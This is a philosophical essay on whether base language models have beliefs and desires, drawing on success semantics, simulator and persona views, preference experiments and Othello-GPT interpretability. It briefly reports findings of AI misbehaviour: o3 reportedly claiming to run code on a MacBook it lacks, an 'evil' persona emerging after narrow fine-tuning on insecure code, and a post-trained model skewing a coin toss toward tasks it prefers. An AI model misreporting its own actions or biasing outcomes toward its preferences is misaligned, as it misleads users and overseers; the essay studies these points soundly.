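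Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, take the opposite view. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that language models have no such intentions, so the models' outputs have no literal meaning. One of their reasons is that a model encodes the word "bat" the same way whichever meaning it has. Another is that training teaches models only to predict tokens. They allow that a model might, at most, have beliefs about correlations between tokens and an intention to predict the missing token.

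The point about encoding applies only to the network's input. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then adjusts the representation of a word to reflect the words before it. A network can therefore represent "bat" differently after a passage about caves and after one about cricket. The point about training relies on the inference that Millière and Buckner criticised, from what a system's training rewarded to what the system does. Their criticism also undermines Hattiangadi and Schoubye's concession, because if training to predict tokens doesn't show that a network lacks other intentions, it doesn't show that the network intends to predict tokens either.

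### Whether an ascribed desire can fix a belief

Success semantics needs some desires whose content we can establish without relying on beliefs, but interpretivists ascribe beliefs and desires together. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes David Lewis's version of the problem, in which we have to work out what a man called Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean, using only the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson's version limits us to the facts about Karl's behaviour.

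When we apply Dennett's method to an animal that we know is dehydrated, we can ascribe a desire to drink before we know where it thinks the water is. We can then rule out the possibility that the animal at the fork in the path hates water and is always wrong about where to find it. Its need plays the role that Whyte gave to basic desires. But according to Frankish, language models have no needs. Without needs to start from, we can only look for the combination of beliefs and desires that best predicts their behaviour, and several combinations may predict it equally well.

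Frankish gives an example of this, though he doesn't think it's a problem. The belief behind ChatGPT's answers might be that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, or that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" can be used to make moves that satisfy the game's rule about truth and evidence. Frankish suspects that both would predict the same behaviour and would therefore be two notations for the same thing.

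An interpretivist may be able to accept this, but success semantics is a theory of truth conditions, and the two beliefs have different ones. Suppose the wedding took place in another town and every book repeats the same mistake. The belief about Balzac is then false, but the belief about the sentence could still be true, because the game accepts well-evidenced statements. If the desire is only to continue texts plausibly, as it might be for a base model, the actual place of the wedding has no bearing on the truth conditions.

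The desire to play the game fits both beliefs, so it doesn't help us choose between them. We could choose the belief about Balzac because it is simpler, as Dennett's rule of parsimony might recommend, but then the simplicity of our description would determine what the belief is about.

People can hold beliefs about Balzac almost as idly. Frankish borrowed the sentence from Dennett, who knew it from Chekhov's play *Three Sisters*. Dennett said that he might bet on it in a quiz show. But a person who believes it and wants to see where Balzac was married can buy a ticket to Berdychiv, and her trip will fail if the wedding was somewhere else. A base model that only continues texts does nothing that would fail because the wedding was somewhere else.

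Evidence from inside the network might narrow the choice. Goldstein and Levinstein expect that theories requiring internal representations will make it easier to settle whether models have beliefs and desires, because researchers can inspect everything that happens in a network. But for success semantics, researchers would need to find both a representation of Balzac or Berdychiv and a state that determines what the network uses this information for. Changing that state would have to change the network's goal but leave the information intact.

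## A character in a story continued by a base model

Suppose a base model receives the opening of a story: "The traveller had drunk nothing since dawn. She was sure there was a well behind the hill, so she". The model will probably continue with something like "kept climbing". We can predict this without knowing anything about its weights, because thirsty people who believe there is a well behind a hill tend to go there. If she had been sure the well was back down the road, we would expect her to turn round.

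The traveller's thirst explains more than the desire to continue texts plausibly, which never varies. It explains why she climbs now and why she will stop looking for water once she has drunk. But the traveller is fictional, so her thirst can give content to a real belief only if it belongs to the network or to something the network produces when it runs.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a story completed by the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants the job himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that the network must model what Linda and David believe, intend and want in order to write this. But the network could model these desires without sharing them, as a detective can when working out what a murderer wants.

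### Simulators and role play

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that a base model relates to its characters roughly as the laws of physics relate to the things they govern. The same laws govern people with opposite aims, as well as rocks, which have no aims. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* contrasts this picture with three kinds of AI that earlier writers had expected: an agent with a built-in goal, a genie that follows orders and an oracle that answers questions. A commenter on *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes a passage in which janus suggests that GPT roleplays without being "a roleplayer", and looks for a word that doesn't imply "that someone is behind the mask".

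Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a player in twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it, but a chatbot never commits to an object, and each answer only narrows the range of objects that would fit. They think a chatbot likewise keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, though it need not represent each of them explicitly. The opening about the traveller fits a woman who is right about the well, one who has misremembered, and one whose guide lied to her. On this account, the network can write "kept climbing" without having selected one of them.

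### The character as a short-lived agent

One can accept that the network has no aims and still think that the character does, just as some things that obey the laws of physics have aims even though the laws themselves have none. Marks and colleagues call a version of this the *operating system* view, on which the network is a neutral simulation engine and any agency in its output belongs to the simulated person. At the other extreme is the *shoggoth* view, on which the network has alien goals of its own and plays characters to serve them. Marks and colleagues leave open which view is right for post-trained assistants, but note that people usually apply the operating system view to base models.

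One objection is that characters don't last long enough to be agents. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss a similar worry, that characters are "too fleeting, too numerous, and too shallow" to count as minds. They reply that some characters are stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that a model can return to in different contexts. They add that researchers have found directions in networks' internal activity that control such profiles. Their main examples are the helpful assistant and an "evil" character that appears in some models after further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. They accept that many other characters have no stable profile behind them. The traveller, who appears in one story, may well be one of those.

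Beckmann and Butlin also think that some of a network's internal states resemble intentions, such as the representation of "rabbit" that guided Claude's couplet about a hungry man who wants a carrot. That state serves to produce a rhyme, so if it is an intention, it isn't the man's. Similarly, a network might have a plan for the traveller to find the well dry, which she certainly doesn't intend.

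### Who decides whether the traveller drinks

Suppose the traveller is an agent for as long as the story lasts. Under success semantics, her belief is about whatever would make her search succeed, but the model generates both the search and its outcome.

Suppose that after "Behind it she found", the network gives a probability of 0.7 to "a well" and 0.3 to "only sand", and that each counts as one token. The sampling program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and picks "a well" if the number is below 0.7. We can then write down the real situations in which her search succeeds, as we did for the animal at the fork:

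{ *w* : the number drawn in *w* is below 0.7 }.

Nobody would say that the traveller has a belief about a random number. If the program always picks the most likely token instead, she succeeds in every situation, so her belief would be true whatever the world was like. In either case, digging a real well behind a real hill would not affect whether she succeeds, even if the story named the hill.

Truth and success can also diverge within the story. The traveller might be wrong about the well but be saved by a rainstorm, or be right about it but have no rope. In most stories, people who are right about where the water is get to drink, and the network has learned this from its training texts. It can therefore reproduce the pattern that Whyte's principle describes, but a novelist can do the same without being thirsty, so reproducing the pattern doesn't show that the network wants water.

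A defender of the character could reply that her world is the story, and that her belief is about the story's well. This reply works better when the text has already settled the facts. If an earlier sentence said that the well dried up years ago, the network will probably write that she finds no water. Her success then depends on that sentence rather than on her own state of mind. A character in a computer game is in a similar position, because the program stores the map separately from whatever controls the character. If a network kept the facts of a story apart from what each character believes about them, those beliefs could be about those facts. But a text leaves most facts open, and if Shanahan and colleagues are right, the network often does too. Even a settled fact can change if the next paragraph reveals that the well has refilled.

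The traveller's thirst comes surprisingly close to passing the four-part test for a basic desire. The network may have a state that represents her thirst, causes it to write about her searching, and stops having this effect once she drinks in the story. She may even seem to learn. If she found water at the well on Monday, the network is more likely to send her there when she is thirsty on Tuesday. But it does so because Monday's success is in the text and it has learned that people remember where they found water. If the story adds that she forgets everything overnight, the network will probably have her start searching again, whereas food strengthens a rat's lever-pressing no matter how anyone describes the rat.

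### A traveller who controls a robot

Now suppose the traveller's commands control a robot with a water sensor. When she says, for example, "go round the hill", a program pauses the model, sends the robot round a real hill, adds the sensor's reading to the text, and lets the model continue. The model still writes the commands but no longer writes the outcome, so if there is no water behind the hill, the reading will show none, even if finding water would have suited the story.

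The program has to pause the model because a base model would otherwise write the sensor reading itself. Even post-trained models sometimes generate text in place of results they should get from outside. Marks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's o3 has described running code on its own MacBook, which it doesn't have.

With the robot, the search succeeds exactly when there is water behind the hill, so the state that led to the command could be a belief about a real place. But this still requires a desire for water. If the network desires only to continue the text plausibly, it succeeds as soon as it writes a plausible command, whatever the sensor detects.

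We could test for a desire for water by watching what the system does after a failed search. If it wants water, it should try other places and stop when the sensor detects some. A base model might do this while the text is about a determined traveller, then have her despair after the third failure because such stories often go that way. Her desire would last only as long as the text supported it, but during that time it would combine with information about the hill to cause actions that could fail in the real world. The robot's traveller is therefore a much better candidate for a short-lived agent than the traveller in the original story.

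### Two characters who want the same job

Even then, it would be hard to attribute the desire to the network itself. Linda and David both want a job that only one of them can have. If every desire that shaped the text belonged to the network, it would want Linda to get the job and also want her not to.

People can have conflicting desires too, such as wanting another drink and wanting to stay sober. These desires compete for control of what the person does, because she can't act on both. Linda's and David's desires don't have to compete in this way, because the network can use hers to write the request and his to write the reference. Making David more ambitious would change his reference without making Linda any less eager when she asks for it.

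This also affects what the beliefs are about, as it did for the animal at the fork. David's lukewarm reference succeeds for him if the employer takes it as a warning. If it were an attempt to help Linda, it would succeed only if the employer missed the hint. To find the belief behind the reference, we therefore have to know whose act it is. In the story, it is David's, but the same network also wrote Linda's part.

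### Looking for a purpose behind the characters

A base model might still have some purpose of its own that affects its text whichever character it writes. One way to look for such a purpose is to prompt the model to write in the first person without specifying the speaker.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B using a direction found in post-trained models. They had the post-trained models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, then subtracted the average internal activity across these roles from the activity of the default assistant. They called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis and added it to the base models' activity while those models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions of each opening at each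 steering strength, and another model sorted the completions into categories.

Steering towards the assistant produced more speakers with supportive or professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants. Both Gemma and Llama produced significantly fewer speakers with a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and less curious.

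The purposes changed with the speakers. If the network had a purpose that showed in such statements, we would expect it to recur whoever was speaking. Lu and colleagues also found that the main dimensions along which roles differ were nearly identical in Gemma's base and post-trained versions. Pretraining therefore seems to supply a repertoire of characters rather than a preference for one of them. But their method would miss any goal that never appears in the network's output.

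Marks and colleagues ran a test that doesn't rely on self-description. In each of 50 texts, a person says that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks the AI does, and the text stops just before the result. One task is among the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourites, such as calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice. The other is among its least favourites, such as writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent. The post-trained model favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. In the example with the dice, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

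If the base model shared these preferences and they influenced its text, it should have leaned the same way. But the researchers chose the tasks using the post-trained model's preferences, so the base model could have other preferences that the test didn't cover.

### Asking a base model what it prefers

Asking a base model directly what it prefers is difficult, because it may not reply in a usable form. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used multiple-choice opinion questions to study how further training changes the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. They first fine-tuned each model on example answers to teach it to reply with an option number. But the opinions in the examples also influenced the models' answers to questions that the training hadn't covered, so those answers are poor evidence of what the base models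 preferred.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaces the questions with openings that a base model can complete, such as "My favorite animal is the". The experimenters train a preference into a model using 50 such openings, then use 50 others to check that the preference extends beyond memorised openings. They use a further 20 prompts to test whether the model has a preference or now names its favourite in every context. A preference that arose naturally in pretraining would need to pass the same checks.

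Another approach is to compare models post-trained from the same base model. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measured preferences over 15 outcomes in two such models, Llama 3.1-70B and Hermes 3.1. Their preferences correlated at only 0.05, while Llama's correlated at 0.60 with those of DeepSeek, an unrelated model. This fits the finding in *Value Drifts* (2025) that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes a model's values. However, Hermes gave a usable answer only 37.1 per cent of the time, so noise may explain much of the disagreement.

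*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about how a network might represent preferences without having a fixed set of its own. It reports a direction in the activity of the post-trained Gemma-3-27B that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. Pushing the activity on one task's words along this direction, and the activity on the other's words the opposite way, could raise the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. Success semantics needs something like this, a state that determines what the network uses its information for.

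But what this state favours depends on the character. Harmless tasks scored 4.52 points higher than harmful ones for the default assistant, but 1.15 points lower for an evil character. Gilg and colleagues found "no clear persona-independent preference attractor", meaning no set of preferences that all the characters tended towards. They worked with post-trained models, and the same kind of steering failed on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, so their results are only suggestive about base models.

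The best candidate for a preference that belongs to a base model comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 54 variants of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which ask about the worst thing instead. For each model, it ranks 82 nouns by the probability the model gave them as answers. Some nouns concern relationships, such as "love", and others individual achievement, such as "success".

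For the greatest thing, Gemma ranked the relationship words higher than Llama did, and Llama ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was much too large to attribute to chance (*F*(1, 208) = 43.2, *p* < .001). The reversal also shows that Gemma doesn't just rank words like "love" highly everywhere. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* included 20 extra prompts to check for that possibility.

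This leaning is stable across wordings and differs between networks. But the two networks may have learned different estimates of how people answer such questions, perhaps because they trained on different texts. The leaning would then reflect information about what people value, which a network can have without valuing anything. The experiment doesn't show that Gemma does anything to promote love, or that any outcome would satisfy the leaning.

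Even preferences that models state consistently may not motivate them. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, seven language models wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for imaginary competitions in which winning would bring about some outcome. They wrote no better for outcomes they had said they preferred, even when the prize was saving 1,000 human lives. Their writing did improve when they were told to try harder.

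Christian and colleagues also varied the question but kept the speaker the same. If the leaning belongs to the network, it should persist when the text makes clear that the speaker is a general, a hermit or a thirsty traveller. Until someone tests this, there is no good evidence that a base model has preferences of its own, distinct from those of the characters it writes.

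## Othello-GPT: how the choice of desire changes the belief

Even without knowing what a network desires, we can find out how much the content of its beliefs depends on that desire. We keep its internal states fixed and work out what they would be beliefs about if it had different desires. Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, is a good test case because researchers have studied its internal states unusually closely.

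### A network that continues games

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT the way developers pretrain a language model. Its texts were lists of moves, in which each of 60 tokens named a square, and it was never given the rules or shown a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. Neither version was rewarded for winning. Even the one trained on championship games only had to predict the moves of players who wanted to win.

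In games it hadn't seen, the random-play network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship network. Memorisation can't explain the random-play network's low error rate, because when the researchers removed every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, a network trained on the rest still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

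They then trained *probes*, small programs that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probes on the random-play network were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for similar probes on an untrained network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

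A probe might find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's activity until the probe reported a different state for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made without the edit. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. The network therefore has states that vary with the board and affect its moves, which is much of what we would want from beliefs about the board.

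### One move and three desires

A miniature game on a single row of eight squares makes it easier to see what a desire adds. Suppose each game starts from one of two arrangements, the first token of the record names the arrangement, and Black moves first.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped row | | | white | black | white | black | white | |
| Solid row | | | white | black | black | black | white | |

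The rows differ only in the middle disc, on square 5. In both, Black can play only on square 2 or square 8. Suppose a network is in a state that leads it to output 8.

If the network wants to make a legal move, its output succeeds in

{ *w* : square 8 is a legal move in *w* }.

This set includes both rows, so the state is a belief that square 8 is legal. It isn't a belief about the middle disc.

If the network wants to continue the record as the player did, its output succeeds in

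{ *w* : the player chose square 8 in *w* }.

A player who moves at random chooses square 8 half the time on either row, so the row doesn't determine the move, and the state is a belief about what the player did.

If the network wants Black to win, whether playing 8 succeeds depends on how the game ends. After Black plays 8, neither player ever has more than one legal move. On the solid row, White can't move, Black plays 2, and the game ends with seven black discs and no white ones. On the striped row, White again has to pass and Black plays 2, but White can then play 1, which traps three black discs and wins by five to three. Playing 8 therefore succeeds only on the solid row, so of these two arrangements, the belief is that the row is solid.

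The network's activity and output are the same in all three cases, but the belief is about a rule, a person's choice or the colour of a disc, depending on which desire we assign to the network.

The desire we attribute to the network also affects how often its beliefs are true. In a random game, at a position with ten legal moves, a belief that a certain move is legal will almost always be true, but a belief that the player chose that move will be false nine times out of ten. It might therefore seem more charitable to suppose that Othello-GPT wants to make legal moves.

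But a network that wanted only to make legal moves could put all its probability on one of them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) explains that training on random games pushes the network towards giving every legal move the same probability. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the last layer that make legal moves less likely. Disabling these neurons raised the probability of the relevant square by an average of 15 per cent, and Lin and colleagues suspect that they help to even out the probabilities. That would be useful to a network that matched random players, but not to one that wanted only legality. If the random-play network has any of the three desires, the desire to continue the record fits it best. In that case, it doesn't fully believe that the player chose square 8, but has something like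 a belief about the odds.

### How much later moves can reveal

If the desire is for legal moves, a single output can't distinguish the two rows, but several moves might. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) separates the validation rule, which gives the legal moves for a board, from the update rule, which gives the next board after a move. Two boards can have the same legal moves now but different ones a few moves later.

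Suppose Black plays 2 and White replies with 1. Black can then play 8 on the striped row, but not on the solid row, where White's reply has turned every disc white and ended the game. A network that wanted every move in its continuation to be legal would therefore need to be right about the middle disc.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues base a test on this idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They use the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that if we describe a rule-governed system with as few states as possible, then for any two states, some continuation is allowed from one but not the other. That continuation may be hard to find. Their example is two boards in a simplified version of Connect-4. No continuation of fewer than four moves can distinguish the boards, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal on both.

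On this test, the random-play Othello-GPT scored 0.98 out of 1 for allowing the same continuations after different openings that led to the same board, and 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures of how well it distinguished different boards. The championship network scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures.

Whether that zero reflects a mistake depends on the desire. Legality depends only on the position, so a network that wanted to make legal moves should ignore how the players reached it. But a network that wanted to continue the record might have good reason to treat two openings that reach the same position differently, because the order of moves can be evidence of the players' habits or strength. Other failures are mistakes whichever of these desires the network has. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the moves with random legal ones, the championship network completed only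 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 per cent for the random-play network.

Even an unlimited number of later moves would leave some ambiguity about the board. In a row of four squares, with the first empty and Black to move, the discs might be white, black, black or white, white, black. In either case Black's only move is square 1, which turns the whole row black, so the same moves are legal from then on. The theorem's most economical description therefore counts the two rows as one state, and a desire for legal moves could never give a network a belief about which one it faced.

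The same reasoning applies to colour. If we swap the colour of every disc and give the other player the move, the same squares are legal now and after any continuation. A desire for legality could therefore support a belief that a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, but not that it is black. Othello-GPT seems to represent the board this way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy, but as black, white or empty with only about 75 per cent accuracy.

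It is also unclear whether later moves test the same state. A commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues points out that a network of this kind can't use its finished representation of one board to compute the next. It has to work out each board from the list of moves, and the only earlier results it can use are partly computed ones. So the state that guides the third move isn't the one that guided the first. We can treat them as two instances of one kind of belief, much as we treat someone's belief about her address as the same from day to day, but this assumes they have the same content.

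### Merged boards and local rules

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board to generalise when they learn a new task. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained a network briefly on 100 labelled games, and looked at how it labelled other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that organised games by board would give two different boards the same label no more often than chance.

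Vafa and colleagues measured how well networks keep different boards apart, on a scale where 1 means fully apart. A network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. The four other types of network they tested showed the same pattern. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the networks often got disc colours wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out the next legal moves.

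This is the same merging we derived in the miniature game, but it is far from complete, since a score of 0.458 is well above zero. The pretrained network also learned to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for a network without pretraining. A player can make legal moves without knowing who is ahead, so the network's states carry information that wouldn't be part of their content if the desire were for legality. These results don't contradict the random-play network's high scores on the earlier test, because that test assessed the moves a network allows and involved no new task.

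Lin and colleagues instead question whether Othello-GPT has a unified representation of the board at all. Their best guess is that it uses many rules, each covering a small part of the board. According to one rule, if someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. When this rule is wrong, later layers correct the error. Some neurons detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, such as G1, and mostly raise the probability of that move.

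A commenter replies that an ordinary program for finding legal moves would look much the same if it ran all its checks at once. That seems right. Success semantics doesn't require beliefs to have a simple mechanism, but it does require states that could serve different goals, like the belief about the bakery. A neuron that only promotes G1 has one use, so we can't separate what it represents from what the network does with it.

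The board representation in the middle of the network is a better candidate for a belief because it influences many moves, though it may not always be necessary. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network sometimes computes the right set of legal moves before it computes the complete board. Editing the board representation still changed the network's moves late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to compute legal moves both with and without a complete board representation.

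### The state behind "Paris"

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take these experiments as striking evidence that Othello-GPT represents a board outside itself. But a program generated the random games without anyone placing discs on a board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) connects the network to a board partly through a convention that assigns each token to a square. Goldstein and Levinstein caution that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar in permitting some sequences and forbidding others.

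This may not matter much for Othello. The list of moves determines the board, so a belief about one can hardly be true while the corresponding belief about the other is false. It may matter more for beliefs about France, because what people write about France does not determine what France is like.

Suppose a base model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". If it wants to continue the text as the writer did, it succeeds in

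{ *w* : the writer wrote "Paris" next in *w* }.

If it wants to state a fact, it succeeds in

{ *w* : Paris is the capital of France in *w* }.

Either belief can be true without the other. If the text is a children's riddle whose answer is "the letter F", only the belief about France is true. If the text is an old guidebook and the French government moved to Lyon last night, only the belief about the text is true.

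Later moves helped distinguish the striped row from the solid one because the middle disc eventually affected which moves were legal. A model's later sentences about French ministries or railways can help in the same way, but only with differences that show up in text. If Paris were not the capital and every writer had still written exactly the same words, a desire to continue texts would succeed and fail in all the same places. Its successes and failures therefore don't distinguish the two worlds, just as with the two rows of four squares.

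Someone who thinks language models have beliefs about the world has a good reply. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world can be a means of predicting text, so training on text may select for it. The model might combine a state about France with a state about the writer. If the writer knows the capital and intends to name it, the output "Paris" matches the text if and only if Paris is the capital. If the model instead represents the writer as a liar, the same state about France could lead it to name another city. Papineau defines each belief's success condition on the assumption that the accompanying beliefs are true. On that definition, even a desire to continue texts can give a belief content about France.

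But the model would produce the same outputs if it instead believed that well-informed people call Paris the capital, and that this writer is well informed and honest. As with Frankish's two beliefs about Balzac, the desire gives us no reason to prefer one pair to the other. So a desire to predict text is compatible with beliefs about the world but isn't enough to show that the model has them.

### Looking inside for the desire

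Researchers can use a network's internal workings to rule out some desires. Li and colleagues measured how much the probability of Othello-GPT's top move changed when they altered its representation of each square. For the random-play network, almost the only squares that affected that probability were those that made the move legal. A network that wanted to win should also respond to discs that affect the result, such as the middle disc in our row. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player who didn't know how they had trained the network "might be able to guess its goal".

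In the championship network, many other squares mattered too. We would expect this from a network that wants to win, but also from one that predicts players who want to win. We could try to distinguish these by giving it the record of a player who keeps blundering. If it wants to win, it should start playing well, whereas if it wants to continue the record, it should predict more blunders.

Evidence for a particular desire is harder to find. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes on the random-play network's activity that could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move had broken. The total probability the network gave to illegal moves stayed low throughout the game, rising to 7.1 per cent near the end. Legality clearly affects what the network computes, but it would do so whether the network wanted to make legal moves or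 predicted the moves of players who always obey the rules.

Success semantics needs a separate state that changes what Othello-GPT uses its board representation for, and none of these experiments has found one. The model's apparent goal seems to consist in the fixed connections from its board representation to its moves. With more detailed measurements, we could find out which desire best describes these connections, but a desire can describe them well even if nothing in the model acts as a desire.

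A different training set might produce a better candidate. Suppose researchers trained a network on records of expert games, each beginning with a label for whether Black was trying to win or lose. On the solid row, the network should output 8 after "win" and 2 after "lose", since playing 2 leaves Black with no discs. If one internal state represented the row and another represented the goal, researchers could edit each separately. Playing 2 loses on both rows, but playing 8 wins only on the solid one, so both actions succeed exactly when the row is solid. The state that represents the row would then have the content we would naturally give it. It would still be unclear whether the goal was the network's own, because the network might only be predicting what a player with that goal would do.

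## A mind that never acts: belief without any desire

None of the cases so far provides convincing evidence that a base model has desires of its own. If it has none, success semantics seems to imply that it believes nothing, because on that theory beliefs get their content from desires.

### Whyte's principle without desires

For the animal at the fork, the content of a belief was the set of situations in which one action fulfilled one desire. Whyte's principle covers any desire that the belief combines with, so if there are several, we have to take the situations that all the sets share. Let *D* be the system's desires, *a*(*b*, *d*) the action that belief *b* and desire *d* would together cause, and *F*(*d*) the outcomes that fulfil *d*. The truth condition of *b* is then the intersection

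*T*(*b*) = ⋂ { *w* : doing *a*(*b*, *d*) in *w* leads to an outcome in *F*(*d*) },

with one set for each *d* in *D*.

Suppose the same belief sends the animal left when it wants water and right when it wants dry ground. Both actions succeed exactly when the water is on the left, so *T*(*b*) contains just those situations. If the animal stops wanting dry ground, its desire for water still gives the same result. A situation belongs to *T*(*b*) unless some desire would go unfulfilled in it. So if the animal stops wanting water as well, no desire can go unfulfilled, and *T*(*b*) contains every situation.

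In a base model without desires, the states that lead to "The Danube flows through Vienna" and "The Danube flows through Paris" would therefore both be true whatever the world was like, so they would have the same content. Whyte's own wording, "that which guarantees the fulfilment of any desire", does not help. Because the model has no desires, snow in Vienna guarantees that all of them are fulfilled, and so does a lack of snow.

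Beliefs that never guide action are much less of a problem for success semantics when the creature has desires. Papineau considers the belief that there are no agents, which could never help anyone act successfully. He suggests that it gets its content from its component concepts, which also occur in beliefs that do guide action. But a model without desires has no beliefs that guide action toward satisfying a desire, so its concepts can't get their content that way.

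We can now state the argument in full:

1. A state is a belief only if it has a truth condition.
2. A state has a truth condition only if Whyte's principle gives it one.
3. In a system without desires, Whyte's principle gives no state a truth condition.
4. A base model has no desires.
5. Therefore, a base model has no beliefs.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. An interpretivist might deny premise 4, which the evidence doesn't prove. Someone could deny premise 3 by taking "any desire" to include desires the system might acquire, but what a state would then lead to may depend on how the system acquired those desires.

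Premise 2 is the most doubtful. It is much stronger than the claim that success semantics is right about creatures that act, because it excludes every other source of truth conditions.

### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagines a species, the Weather Watchers, that seems to be a counterexample to premise 2. They are intelligent, rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and desires. A Watcher might see dark clouds, expect rain and hope it holds off until evening. But Watchers can't move or speak, and they have no disposition to do either.

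The Watchers differ from people with paralysis because they have no dispositions to act. Milligan (2007) points out in *Whimsical Desires* that a paralysed person still has such dispositions, which is part of what makes the condition frustrating.

Strawson used the story to argue against the view that wanting something is a disposition to act, and Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the argument succeeds. Milligan adds more ordinary examples, such as wanting a friend's theory about a distant planet to be true, for the friend's sake, without being disposed to do anything about it.

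The story is also a problem for Whyte's principle. The Watchers have desires, but their beliefs and desires never combine to cause an action, so again there are no sets to intersect. Yet a Watcher who sees the clouds and expects rain surely has a belief about rain.

Papineau's version of the principle concerns only what would happen if the believer were to act. To apply it to a Watcher, we would have to imagine turning the Watcher into an agent. Strawson rejects this way of finding out what something is disposed to do. As Milligan explains, a pile of the chemicals in your body isn't disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, even though it would applaud if someone first organised it into you. Milligan also rules out imagining changes in what an agent finds desirable. Otherwise, Gandhi would count as disposed to mass murder, because he would have tried to kill people if he had come to think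 it desirable.

Milligan allows that such cases may involve a disposition to acquire a disposition, and cites Smith's reply in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998) that the difference between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire one is a quibble. Success semanticists could accept this reply, since they need only a fact about what a Watcher would do if it had legs. But that depends on how we connect the legs. We could connect them so that a Watcher that expects rain and wants to stay dry walks under a tree, or so that the same two states make it walk into the open. The first connection seems right only because we already know that the Watcher expects rain.

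We can now imagine a Watcher without desires. According to Roughley, Strawson ties wanting closely to pleasure and displeasure, so this Watcher should not enjoy or dislike anything either. It still sees the clouds, remembers that similar clouds brought rain yesterday, and expects rain again. If the sun comes out instead, it revises its expectations.

There is a good case for calling this Watcher a believer. If a person suddenly lost interest in everything, we wouldn't expect her to stop believing that Paris is in France. Schwitzgebel's theory in *Why I evince no worry about super-spartans* (2017) fits this judgement. He thinks a belief is a set of dispositions, which include dispositions to feel surprise, form mental images and draw conclusions, as well as to act. The Watcher still has many of the inner dispositions without having any desires.

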